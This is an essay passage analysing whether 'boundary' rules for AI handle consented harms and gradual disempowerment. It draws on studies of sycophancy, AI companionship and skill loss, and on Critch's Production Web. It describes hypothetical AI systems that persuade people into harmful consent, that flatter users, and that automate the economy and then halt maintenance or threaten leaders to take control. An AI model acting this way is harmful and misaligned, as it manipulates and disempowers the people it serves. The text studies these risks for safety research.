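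Critch lists a network's firewall as an example of a boundary, but a crawler doesn't breach it, because it requests public pages the same way any reader does and the server is there to answer such requests. Enough requests can still shut a site down, and Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers have done this to some small code-hosting sites. Not every bot belongs to an AI company, so total bot traffic overstates AI's share, but the timing and size of the increase still make AI training a likely cause of much of it.

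Wikipedia is also losing human readers. In October 2025 Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. He attributed the decline to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's own text, and to younger people looking for information on social video platforms. The 8% figure doesn't separate these causes. Fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers and donors, which could worsen the articles that both readers and AI systems depend on.

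Researchers have better evidence about AI's effect on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. The site was already declining before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate AI's effect. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and with mathematics sites, where it was less helpful at the time. Relative to those sites, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets a faster answer and harms nobody, but the next person with the same problem can't find that conversation.

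The attention of experts can run out too. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data for a vast number of other products, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them AI-generated. Fewer than 5% of reports since the start of 2025 had described a real flaw, compared with more than 15% before. Each sender used an address that curl had published for such reports. The payments attracted careless reports even without AI, but AI let people write a plausible one with almost no effort, while a volunteer still needed hours to check it.

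Variety is harder to recognise as a resource because nobody notices using it up. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4 first. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative and better written, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with, but those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone. Every writer who accepted an idea had a good reason to, and the loss appeared only across the stories as a group. All the ideas came from one model, so writers who used different models, or gave the same model different starting points, might lose less variety, just as the nine agents did better when each received a different number.

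## Damage that people agree to

A boundary rule needs an exception for consent, or it would forbid tumour surgery, vaccinations and tattoos even for people who want them. But even a perfect mathematical version of that exception would permit harmful acts as well as helpful ones.

The exception permits an act as soon as the person agrees to it, and the formal definition puts hardly any limit on how the AI gets that agreement, provided it only talks. An AI that may not inject a woman with an untested drug without her consent may spend a week persuading her to ask for the injection, then give it to her. The persuasion and the injection both satisfy the rule, even if the drug ruins her health.

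Many consented harms cross no boundary, so they don't need the exception for consent. The game that cost a man his savings was habit-forming, but it crossed no boundary that he had to permit. People instead cite his consent to defend the AI, pointing out that he was an adult, had read the warning and wasn't forced to play.

A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks whether euthanasia always violates a boundary, and how much of a toxin one person may give another before it becomes a violation. The commenter's examples range from the carbon dioxide in someone's breath to a little alcohol and then a lot, and the commenter doubts that a single rule could cover them all. Consent seems to matter at least as much as the dose. Serving a customer a fourth whisky is quite different from slipping the same amount into her lemonade.

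### When a yes counts

Doctors and lawyers usually set three conditions for valid consent. The person has to be competent, meaning able to understand and weigh this particular choice. She needs the relevant information. She also has to choose voluntarily, without threats or manipulation.

Competence depends on the decision and on the moment. Someone can be competent to choose lunch but not to sell a house, or competent today but not during a breakdown. An AI with millions of users will talk to many people when they may be less competent than usual. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Roughly one in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

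It is harder to judge whether a customer is well enough informed when the AI knows more about him than he does. Suppose the warning on the game gives the risk of a serious habit as 2 in 100, which is correct for players in general. From the way this man plays, the AI estimates his own risk at 40 in 100. He has read an accurate warning but hasn't seen the estimate that matters to him.

A person can consent voluntarily without having good alternatives. A patient who will die without an operation has little choice, but the consent she gives her surgeon is still valid. A mugger's victim also has little choice, but his agreement to hand over his wallet is not valid, because the mugger created the danger. An AI that offers help with a problem it didn't cause is like the surgeon, at least in whether the consent it receives is voluntary.

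A capable AI could often meet the conditions for valid consent better than a human salesperson. It could explain the risks in the customer's first language, test whether she understood them, and wait a week before asking again. The difficult cases are therefore those in which a person comes to harm even though her consent looks flawless.

### Worse off, but wronged?

An old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, holds that a willing person suffers no wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made it central to his four-volume work from the 1980s, *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. He distinguished between setting back someone's interests and wronging that person. On this view, consent can remove the wrong without reducing the damage.

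| Case | Is the person worse off? | Has anyone wronged the person? |
|---|---|---|
| A boxer suffers a broken nose in a fair match | Yes | No, because he agreed to fight |
| A surgeon removes a tumour although the patient refused, and she recovers | No | Yes, because the decision was hers |
| A ship's captain pays far too much for a rescue | No, because he would otherwise lose the ship | Disputed |
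| The man loses his savings to the game | Yes | Disputed |

davidad's separate injunctions against doing harm and against disrespecting autonomy rest on a similar distinction, which he borrows from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*. A consent exception serves the second injunction well. But if an AI treats consent as settling the first one too, it will count the man's losses as no harm at all.

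John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends people's freedom to do what they like with their own lives, but makes an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought society should refuse to enforce that contract, because we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up the liberty to make any later choices.

The trouble with this argument is that many respectable choices also close off later ones, such as enlisting in the army for years or having an irreversible operation. Feinberg preferred to justify the refusal by doubt about whether the choice was voluntary. Few people would sell themselves into slavery with a clear mind, courts can't easily identify those few, and a mistake would be terrible. He proposed that the riskier a choice is and the harder its result is to undo, the more voluntary it should have to be. By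 this standard, ticking a box may be enough for a month's subscription but not for handing over control of one's money for life.

A few people already treat an AI somewhat as Mill's slave would treat a master. Sharma and colleagues found users who called Claude "Master", asked its permission for basic decisions and said it knew better than they did. The pattern was rare, and some of it was role play. The researchers don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. Unlike Mill's slave, these users could also stop at any time.

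Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) examines bargains that leave both sides better off and still seem unfair. In an English case from 1903, the master of a tug refused to give a ship in danger a rope for less than £1,000. The ship's master agreed to pay, and the court later cut the payment to £200. Even at £1,000, the ship's master had gained from the deal, because a wreck would have cost him far more. Wertheimer suggests judging whether such a price is fair by comparing it with the price in a competitive market, where a seller can't take advantage of one buyer's desperation.

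An AI could make this kind of offer to everybody. Suppose a hearing-aid repair costs the AI's owner €30 and would sell for €40 in a competitive market. The AI estimates the most that each customer would pay and asks for €1 less. A man who needs his hearing aid for a job interview tomorrow would pay up to €400, so the AI charges him €399. He agrees freely and gains €1 from the repair, but he would have gained €360 at the competitive price. davidad's test wouldn't count this as piercing a boundary, because the AI did nothing to corrupt the man's wish to hear.

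But it isn't obvious that the AI should be stopped. If it could lawfully have refused to repair the hearing aid, it seems odd to say that repairing it for €399 treats the man worse than refusing would. Forbidding the deal might leave him with no repair. Wertheimer accepted that the state may have good reason to allow an exploitative bargain. A price cap would help the man more than a ban, but somebody would have to decide what a fair price is, and the boundary between the man and the AI doesn't determine that.

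### An AI that shapes the wish it satisfies

In all these cases, people already wanted what they were offered. The captain, for example, wanted to save his ship before the tug appeared. When a person agrees to something she already wanted, her agreement is evidence that it suits her. Her agreement is weaker evidence if the AI spent the previous month making her want it.

The best experimental evidence on this comes from a study of AI companions, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. It varied the model's warmth in small steps by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. People talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for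 four weeks.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people grew more attached over the month. Their sadness when the conversations ended increased faster with the warm versions, and averaged 6 points higher. People who used the warm versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

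Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", which psychologists also see, in a much more severe form, in addiction. Growing attachment alongside fading excitement needn't be a bad sign, because the same happens in good human relationships. But people in those relationships usually come to feel better understood, and in this study that feeling declined from week to week. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Still, an average difference of 6 points in sadness is small, and most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access and might have felt much as they would at the end of a pleasant evening class.

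Moderately warm models scored highest on both appeal and attachment, above the warmest ones. By Kirk and colleagues' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm. A developer who trained a model on people's first impressions would overestimate how much they would like its warmth a month later.

Flattery can also make people want more of it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

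Cheng and colleagues then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a critical AI. Those who talked with the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. In a related experiment with written scenarios, telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't weaken its effect on their judgement. So labelling the adviser as an AI would do little to protect people.

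These experiments compared a flattering AI with one that disapproved of what people had done, so some of the effect may come from the criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral AI as the comparison. In one study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict made them no more likely to blame the other person and no less likely to consider that person's point of view.

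A longer study did find a difference. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks or use no AI. People with the flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their real social life than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

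In a further study, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. These are reasonable things to want from a conversation, but an AI that learns from such choices will learn to flatter, and each user will have chosen the result.

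### Small bargains with a large total

An AI can also get someone to accept an amount of harm that nobody would agree to all at once, by offering it in small steps. The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never move down. Each step looks worth taking, but at the end he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

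The man knows from the start where the steps lead and consents to each one without being deceived. His mistake is to compare each setting only with the one before it. He would do better to choose a stopping point in advance, say setting 15, and keep to it, even though setting 16 will look slightly better once he reaches 15.

The habit-forming game could work the same way. Suppose it offers an extra life for €2 and the man buys six a day, so that in two years he spends €8,760. He never had to approve that total, and the AI may never have planned for it. A running total beside the price would help him, but it wouldn't solve Quinn's puzzle, because the next €2 would still look trivial beside the €5,000 he had already spent.

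People also give up skills in small pieces. Each task they hand to an AI takes away a little practice, and handing over every task takes away nearly all of it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 mostly junior programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and they were not significantly faster. Programmers who asked the AI for explanations as well as code tended to learn more than those who let it do the work.

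That trial measured skills people failed to acquire. The most striking evidence that people can lose skills they already have comes from an observational study of colonoscopies at four Polish hospitals (Budzyń et al., 2025). Before the hospitals introduced AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. After several months in which they sometimes used AI, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without it. Differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop. If AI did cause the drop, it mainly harmed patients, who had not agreed to it.

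Losing a skill isn't always a loss to the person, as Sharma and colleagues point out. Few sailors are worse off because satellite navigation has made them forget how to steer by the stars. Sharma and colleagues draw the line at skills that people need to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values and to act on that judgement. A programmer who will always have an AI may not need to know the library. But she will need some of that knowledge to notice when the AI's code is wrong, and she can't easily tell in advance how much. (What happens when a whole society gives up the same skills is a different problem.)

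### Agreeing on behalf of a later self

Some agreements last so long that the person who bears the loss is no longer much like the person who agreed. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a great estate and intends to give the land to the peasants. Afraid that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he does beg her, so whatever she decides, she will go against something he sincerely asked of her.

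An ordinary contract has the same problem, but an AI can add to it by influencing how the person changes. The man with the game agreed at the start, and he agreed again two years later, when he renewed his subscription after losing his job. The renewal is weaker evidence than it looks that he doesn't regret the first agreement, because two years of playing had shaped him by then. If the same AI influenced him both times, neither agreement does much to settle whether the harm was acceptable.

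The data on Claude show that regret is an unreliable warning. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because Claude wrote every word of a message to a partner. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

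Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. That share fell below average where people had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret, such as writing "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. It stayed above average where people had apparently adopted a false belief. Most of those people went on believing it, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

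In the December sample, 0.018% of conversations showed signs that Claude had led someone to act against their own values, and 0.048% showed signs that someone had adopted a false belief. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 18,000 and 48,000 cases daily. These are rough figures from automatic classifiers that saw one conversation at a time. The classifiers probably miss many cases, because people who regret following advice don't often come back to tell the AI.

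People can sometimes consent for a later self. Those who have children, emigrate or join a religious order know that the decision will change what they care about, and we don't consider their choices invalid for that reason. But they usually have friends and relatives who remember what they used to want and who gain nothing from the change. About a quarter of the conversations in which people relied on Claude at least moderately involved someone whose other sources of support had collapsed.

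### What companionship does to people

Researchers have studied reliance on AI for company more than any other consented harm, and the results are less alarming than the headlines suggest. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. In the revised version of the paper, they found no significant effect of any of these conditions on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

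An earlier version reported that the voices did better than text once the analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. But people assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for about 6 minutes a day and people assigned text for about 4, so the assignment had changed the usage time that the analysis held fixed. Such an adjustment can produce differences that the voices didn't cause.

Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even allowing for how they had been at the start. Participants chose how much to use it, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the fall might be an effect of the chatbot or of the time of year.

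A large survey from November 2026 has the same limitation. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and in the typical country a third had used AI as a companion. According to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, those who had were at about 70% higher odds of severe loneliness after adjustment for other factors. If a quarter of similar young people who had not used AI as a companion were very lonely, about 36% of those who had would be.

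The survey can't show whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI makes them lonelier or whether something else explains both, as Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) points out. In 14 of the countries the sample wasn't random. The young people also hadn't generally swapped friends for software, since 93% in the typical country had a close friend they saw in person. (Many of them were under 18, so their consent raises doubts about competence that an adult's wouldn't.)

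Studies that follow people over time have found mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Among people who kept using a chatbot, however, how much they had used it for company had only a small negative direct association with their later well-being, which could easily be due to chance.

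Chatbots can also help lonely people. Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester students to two weeks of contact with a chatbot, contact with a stranger or short journal entries. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that the stranger helped more than the chatbot. This result supports offering lonely students a stranger to text, but it gives little reason to take the chatbot away from a student who has nobody.

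### The case for leaving people alone

An AI that overrules people's consent for their own good clearly violates their boundaries. If it blocks the man's bank card to keep him from the game, it takes control of actions that were his. davidad's reason for objecting to the concrete around a house applies here, since people can typically spend their own money. A patient who refuses an operation has as much right to decide as one who asks for it. If the consent exception covered only sensible decisions, it would protect neither patient.

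People may also have good reasons for choices that look harmful from outside. Mountaineers accept a real chance of death because they love climbing. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may know that it isn't a friend and still prefer it to silence. Mill argued that a person usually knows his own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone who wants to correct him. Regret doesn't show that a choice was foolish, either. If 98 in 100 players enjoy a game without trouble, the other two can regret starting even though the risk was worth taking at the time.

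The evidence gives this argument some support. Severe problems were rare in the Claude conversations, and people in the ChatGPT experiment used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the five they had agreed to. People also don't follow an AI blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, though it also describes one in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

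Giving an AI the power to set consent aside creates a further danger. Almost every choice rests on incomplete information and on wishes that somebody else helped to form, so an AI that could disregard choices on those grounds could disregard nearly all of them. To decide when to do so, it would need a detailed theory of what is good for each person, which the boundary approach was meant to avoid.

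I find no good answer to this argument in cases where the AI would have to use force. Mill himself allowed very little force. In his example, you may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and wants to take the risk, you have to let him cross.

But Mill's example doesn't give anyone a right to sell the man a ticket to the bridge. An AI can decline to offer the game without overruling him, because he can look for it elsewhere. Nor does it overrule him by telling him that his own risk is 40 in 100, or by letting him cancel whenever he likes. Declining also disappoints the players who would have come to no harm, and it starts to look like force if one AI is the only supplier of something people need. But it leaves the man's decision with him, so people who object to overruling consent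 can still expect an AI to do more than obtain it.

How much more to ask depends on where the wish came from. Two men might tick the same box under the same warning. One has loved this kind of game since he was a boy and went looking for it. The other had no interest in games until an AI persuaded him to like them over six months of friendly conversation. Most people would hold the AI more responsible for the second man's losses. Critch's formula gives both men a score of 0, and davidad's test would distinguish them only if the conversations had made the second man behave in ways that a model of ordinary people couldn't predict.

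## Slow change made of permitted steps

A hospital lets an AI plan its staff rotas, a bank lets one approve its loans, and a ministry lets one draft its regulations. Each is entitled to do this and probably gains from it. But if enough organisations make the same choice, people may no longer have much say in how their society runs, although nobody took it from them. Structural change is a shift in institutions, markets or power that results from many separately permitted acts like these.

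As an illustration of how far small steps can go, and not as a forecast, suppose that each year people hand over to AI 5% of the decisions they still make.

| Years | Share of the original decisions people still make |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 45 | 10% |

People lose their majority in the fourteenth year, when the handover is only about half the size of the first. Each handover is smaller than the last, so anyone who accepted the first would find it hard to call a later one too big.

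People can make few decisions and still have influence. Shareholders make almost none of a company's decisions, but they can replace its directors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to regain it. Their chance of regaining it depends largely on what institutions still need from them.

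### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose that influence. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen such a system run without people.

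| System | What it has needed from people | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and the spending that wages pay for | Most work, and many decisions about buying and investing |
| Culture | People to create ideas, believe them and pass them on | Creating, selecting and spreading ideas |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, police, officials and willing compliance | Tax revenue (from AI profits), surveillance, administration and the drafting of laws |

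In the economy, people have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, they lose that income unless someone redistributes the money. Companies that insist on human managers fall behind faster rivals. An employer can copy an AI using only computing power, instead of spending years training an expert. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes handing the work to AI necessary sooner.

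Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might grow richer while controlling an ever smaller share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear with them, because they needed living people to spread them. An AI that writes and passes on ideas removes this crude safety limit. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it online, the writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce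 it easily.

States have depended on people for money and force. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, and that this helped bring about democracy two generations later. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. This is probably the best historical evidence for the argument, but it isn't conclusive. Norway found a lot of oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because it already had strong institutions. Most countries now adopting AI also start with institutions of some kind, so Norway's case may be as relevant as the others.

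### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the connections between these systems. People might hope that the same connections would let the systems correct one another, for instance by using the state to protect workers. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both public attitudes and the law. A company that profits from replacing people with AI has a similar reason to lobby against rules that would slow it down, and each success gives it more money for lobbying.

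Even a successful correction can move a problem from the economy to politics. Suppose a worker pays €10,000 a year in tax and then loses her job to AI. The government taxes the AI companies and pays her €10,000 a year. She can still buy food, and her income is safer from the market, but it now depends more on political decisions by a government that no longer needs her taxes.

None of this requires an AI that wants power or a person who intends to disempower anyone. A minister may automate the army only because a rival country is doing so. But *Gradual Disempowerment* supports these links mostly with mechanisms and historical comparisons, and doesn't estimate how strong they are. One loss could lead to a collapse of influence if the links are strong, but weak links might leave people poorer in one area and still in charge elsewhere.

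### Looking for the boundary

Each handover in this story would pass a boundary specification. The bank and an AI supplier both consent to a contract. The loan officers who lose their jobs learn about it from a letter, so infiltration is 0 bits. The handover also passes davidad's prediction-error test, since a model of ordinary people would predict that a bank signs a contract that saves money. If the test compares the world with and without this particular supplier, there is hardly any difference, because the bank would have hired a competitor.

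The consent also covers fewer people than it seems to. The bank agreed to hand over its loans and the ministry its drafting, but a citizen who signed neither contract loses influence over both activities. She has no say in either contract because neither intrudes on her body, home or mind.

The model of a typical human life could include the ability to change the law, much as davidad's model includes the ability to walk to nearby streets. The test might then detect that people had lost this ability, but it still couldn't identify the act that took it away, because no single year's handover in the illustration was enough to do so.

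A boundary rule would still block some of the worst routes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automated armies and police would remove an old check on governments, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI that respected boundaries would also refuse, and more reliably than frightened conscripts, but it would refuse to arrest a burglar too. A government would therefore want an exception for lawful force, and it could widen that exception if it no longer depended on its citizens.

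### Critch's Production Web

Critch described this kind of process a year before he published his definition of boundaries. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains several versions of a story about what he calls the Production Web.

In the first version, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies without it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster than people can. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

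Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove in court that consumers are worse off. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. By the time people agree that the companies don't serve their long-term interests, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original the companies stopped using banks. The ending is the same each time because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and if one wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. He calls such a process robust because it survives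 disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who performs which step.

Boundary rules would stop very little of this. In the fastest version, automated organisations send lethal drones to some heads of state to pressure them to give up their nuclear weapons. A boundary specification would forbid the drones to fire but would allow the threat, because it reaches the leaders through their eyes. The slower versions involve no comparable act before the resources run out, and Critch's formula doesn't count that loss, just as it doesn't count an empty aquifer.

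Critch thinks the disaster can be correctly explained either as many agents each contributing a little or as competitive pressure gradually pushing people out. The natural remedy for the first is to give each agent a strong aversion to sidelining humanity, and the remedy for the second is to reduce the pressure, for example by changing how companies compete. He thinks both are probably necessary. A boundary specification also targets the agents, but it is weaker than the aversion Critch proposes, because an AI can satisfy it without caring whether people keep any influence.

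By 2024 he had become more alarmed. Kulveit and colleagues quote him as seeing an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, most likely by automating enough industries to sustain an economy without people. The figure is his personal judgement.

### Risks that have no culprit

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already made a more general version of Critch's point in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observe that people usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, which both direct attention to the last link in a chain of causes, such as a terrorist or a faulty program. They propose adding a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives so that harm follows even if everyone uses it as intended.

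Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the railways of 1914. On one interpretation, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise their whole armies quickly or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into a world war even though the trains worked perfectly. In such a situation, changing one person's behaviour would not change the danger much. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

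A fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows that an apparent accident can also have structural causes. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit.

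The crash crossed a boundary, so a boundary specification would have counted it. But the pressure on the engineers would have continued and could have led to another shortcut. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats one form of structural risk as essentially the same idea as Critch's agent-agnostic processes. It also warns that the category has unclear limits if it covers every risk with especially important structural causes, and the Uber case illustrates why.

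### When the maintenance stops

The commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* used the example of an AI halting its maintenance to argue directly against boundary rules. The AI automates the whole economy and waits until people have completely lost the ability to run it. It can then kill them just by stopping work.

davidad's verdict on the withheld cure points the same way, since stopping maintenance looks like the same kind of omission on a much larger scale.

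A commenter in the thread tries to save the boundary rule by appealing to promises. If Alice makes Bob a promise, she gives him a piece of herself, and he plans his life around it. If she takes it back on terms they didn't agree to, she steals from him, and theft violates a boundary. An AI that agreed to support people and then broke the agreement would therefore be a thief. The commenter offers this argument tentatively, ending it with a question mark.

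The reply does deal with an AI that made an open-ended promise. But suppose 10,000 companies each rent AI services on twelve-month contracts, and the suppliers let them all expire. Nobody has broken a promise, because nobody promised to keep civilisation running. The reply is also far from the original definition. Neither a membrane nor a measure of infiltration can detect a broken promise, so the AI would need a list of agreements and their terms, which is closer to contract law.

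By the time maintenance stops, people have already lost the ability to take over, and they lost it during the years when the service was excellent. If the AI kept its promise forever, they would survive but be just as dependent. Courts usually respond to a broken contract by awarding money, which is little use to people who can't restart the power grid.

The commenter concludes that no finite list of duties could ensure humanity's survival. The example doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A short list could include a duty to keep enough people able to run essential systems, and that duty would prevent this particular disaster.

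### Workers' share of income

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to track people's influence, including labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. There are decades of data on labour's share, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable series for the other two, so the 5% a year in the illustration could be much too high or much too low. The nearest measurements are of effects on individuals. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that severe distortions of people's beliefs, values or actions were rare in conversations with Claude.

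*Gradual Disempowerment* describes labour's share of US GDP as remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century. But a narrower official measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached a record low of 52.8% (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). In the third quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series was 1.6% lower than a year earlier. At that pace, the share would halve in about 43 years.

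AI can explain only a small part of this, if any. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, long before companies used large language models. *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) lists weaker bargaining power, technological change and globalisation as older causes. Between 1980 and 2025, US productivity rose by more than 90% and hourly pay by only 33%. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, believes that even the economy's recent productivity gains predate AI.

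The figures are therefore consistent with the first step of the argument but don't confirm it. The later steps also seem slow or uncertain, since American workers have lost about a fifth of their share since 1960 and still have the vote. A share close to zero might have quite different effects, but no country has experienced one.

### Do models and their users narrow each other's views?

There is some evidence about culture too. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model learns opinions from its users, repeats them as though it were an independent authority, and then learns them again from users who have become more confident in them. The population may eventually settle on a false belief that new evidence can no longer change.

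Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number from noisy observations. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. People don't realise that the AI's view already contains their own, so they count their own evidence twice. Everyone locks in to a wrong answer if

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

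and otherwise they converge on the truth. The left-hand side is roughly the factor by which one round trip through the AI multiplies the weight of old opinions. If it exceeds 1, that weight grows exponentially, while new observations add weight only at a steady rate, so early mistakes win. With 100 people, weights of 0.09 give 0.81 and the group finds the truth. Weights of 0.11 give 1.21 and it never does.

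For an AI with a million users, any weights above 0.001 would exceed the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. In reality, people also check facts and talk to one another, and a model can learn from sources other than its users.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 agents repeatedly consulted an authority without knowing that it had formed its views from theirs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, simulated both the agents and the authority, so the result may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

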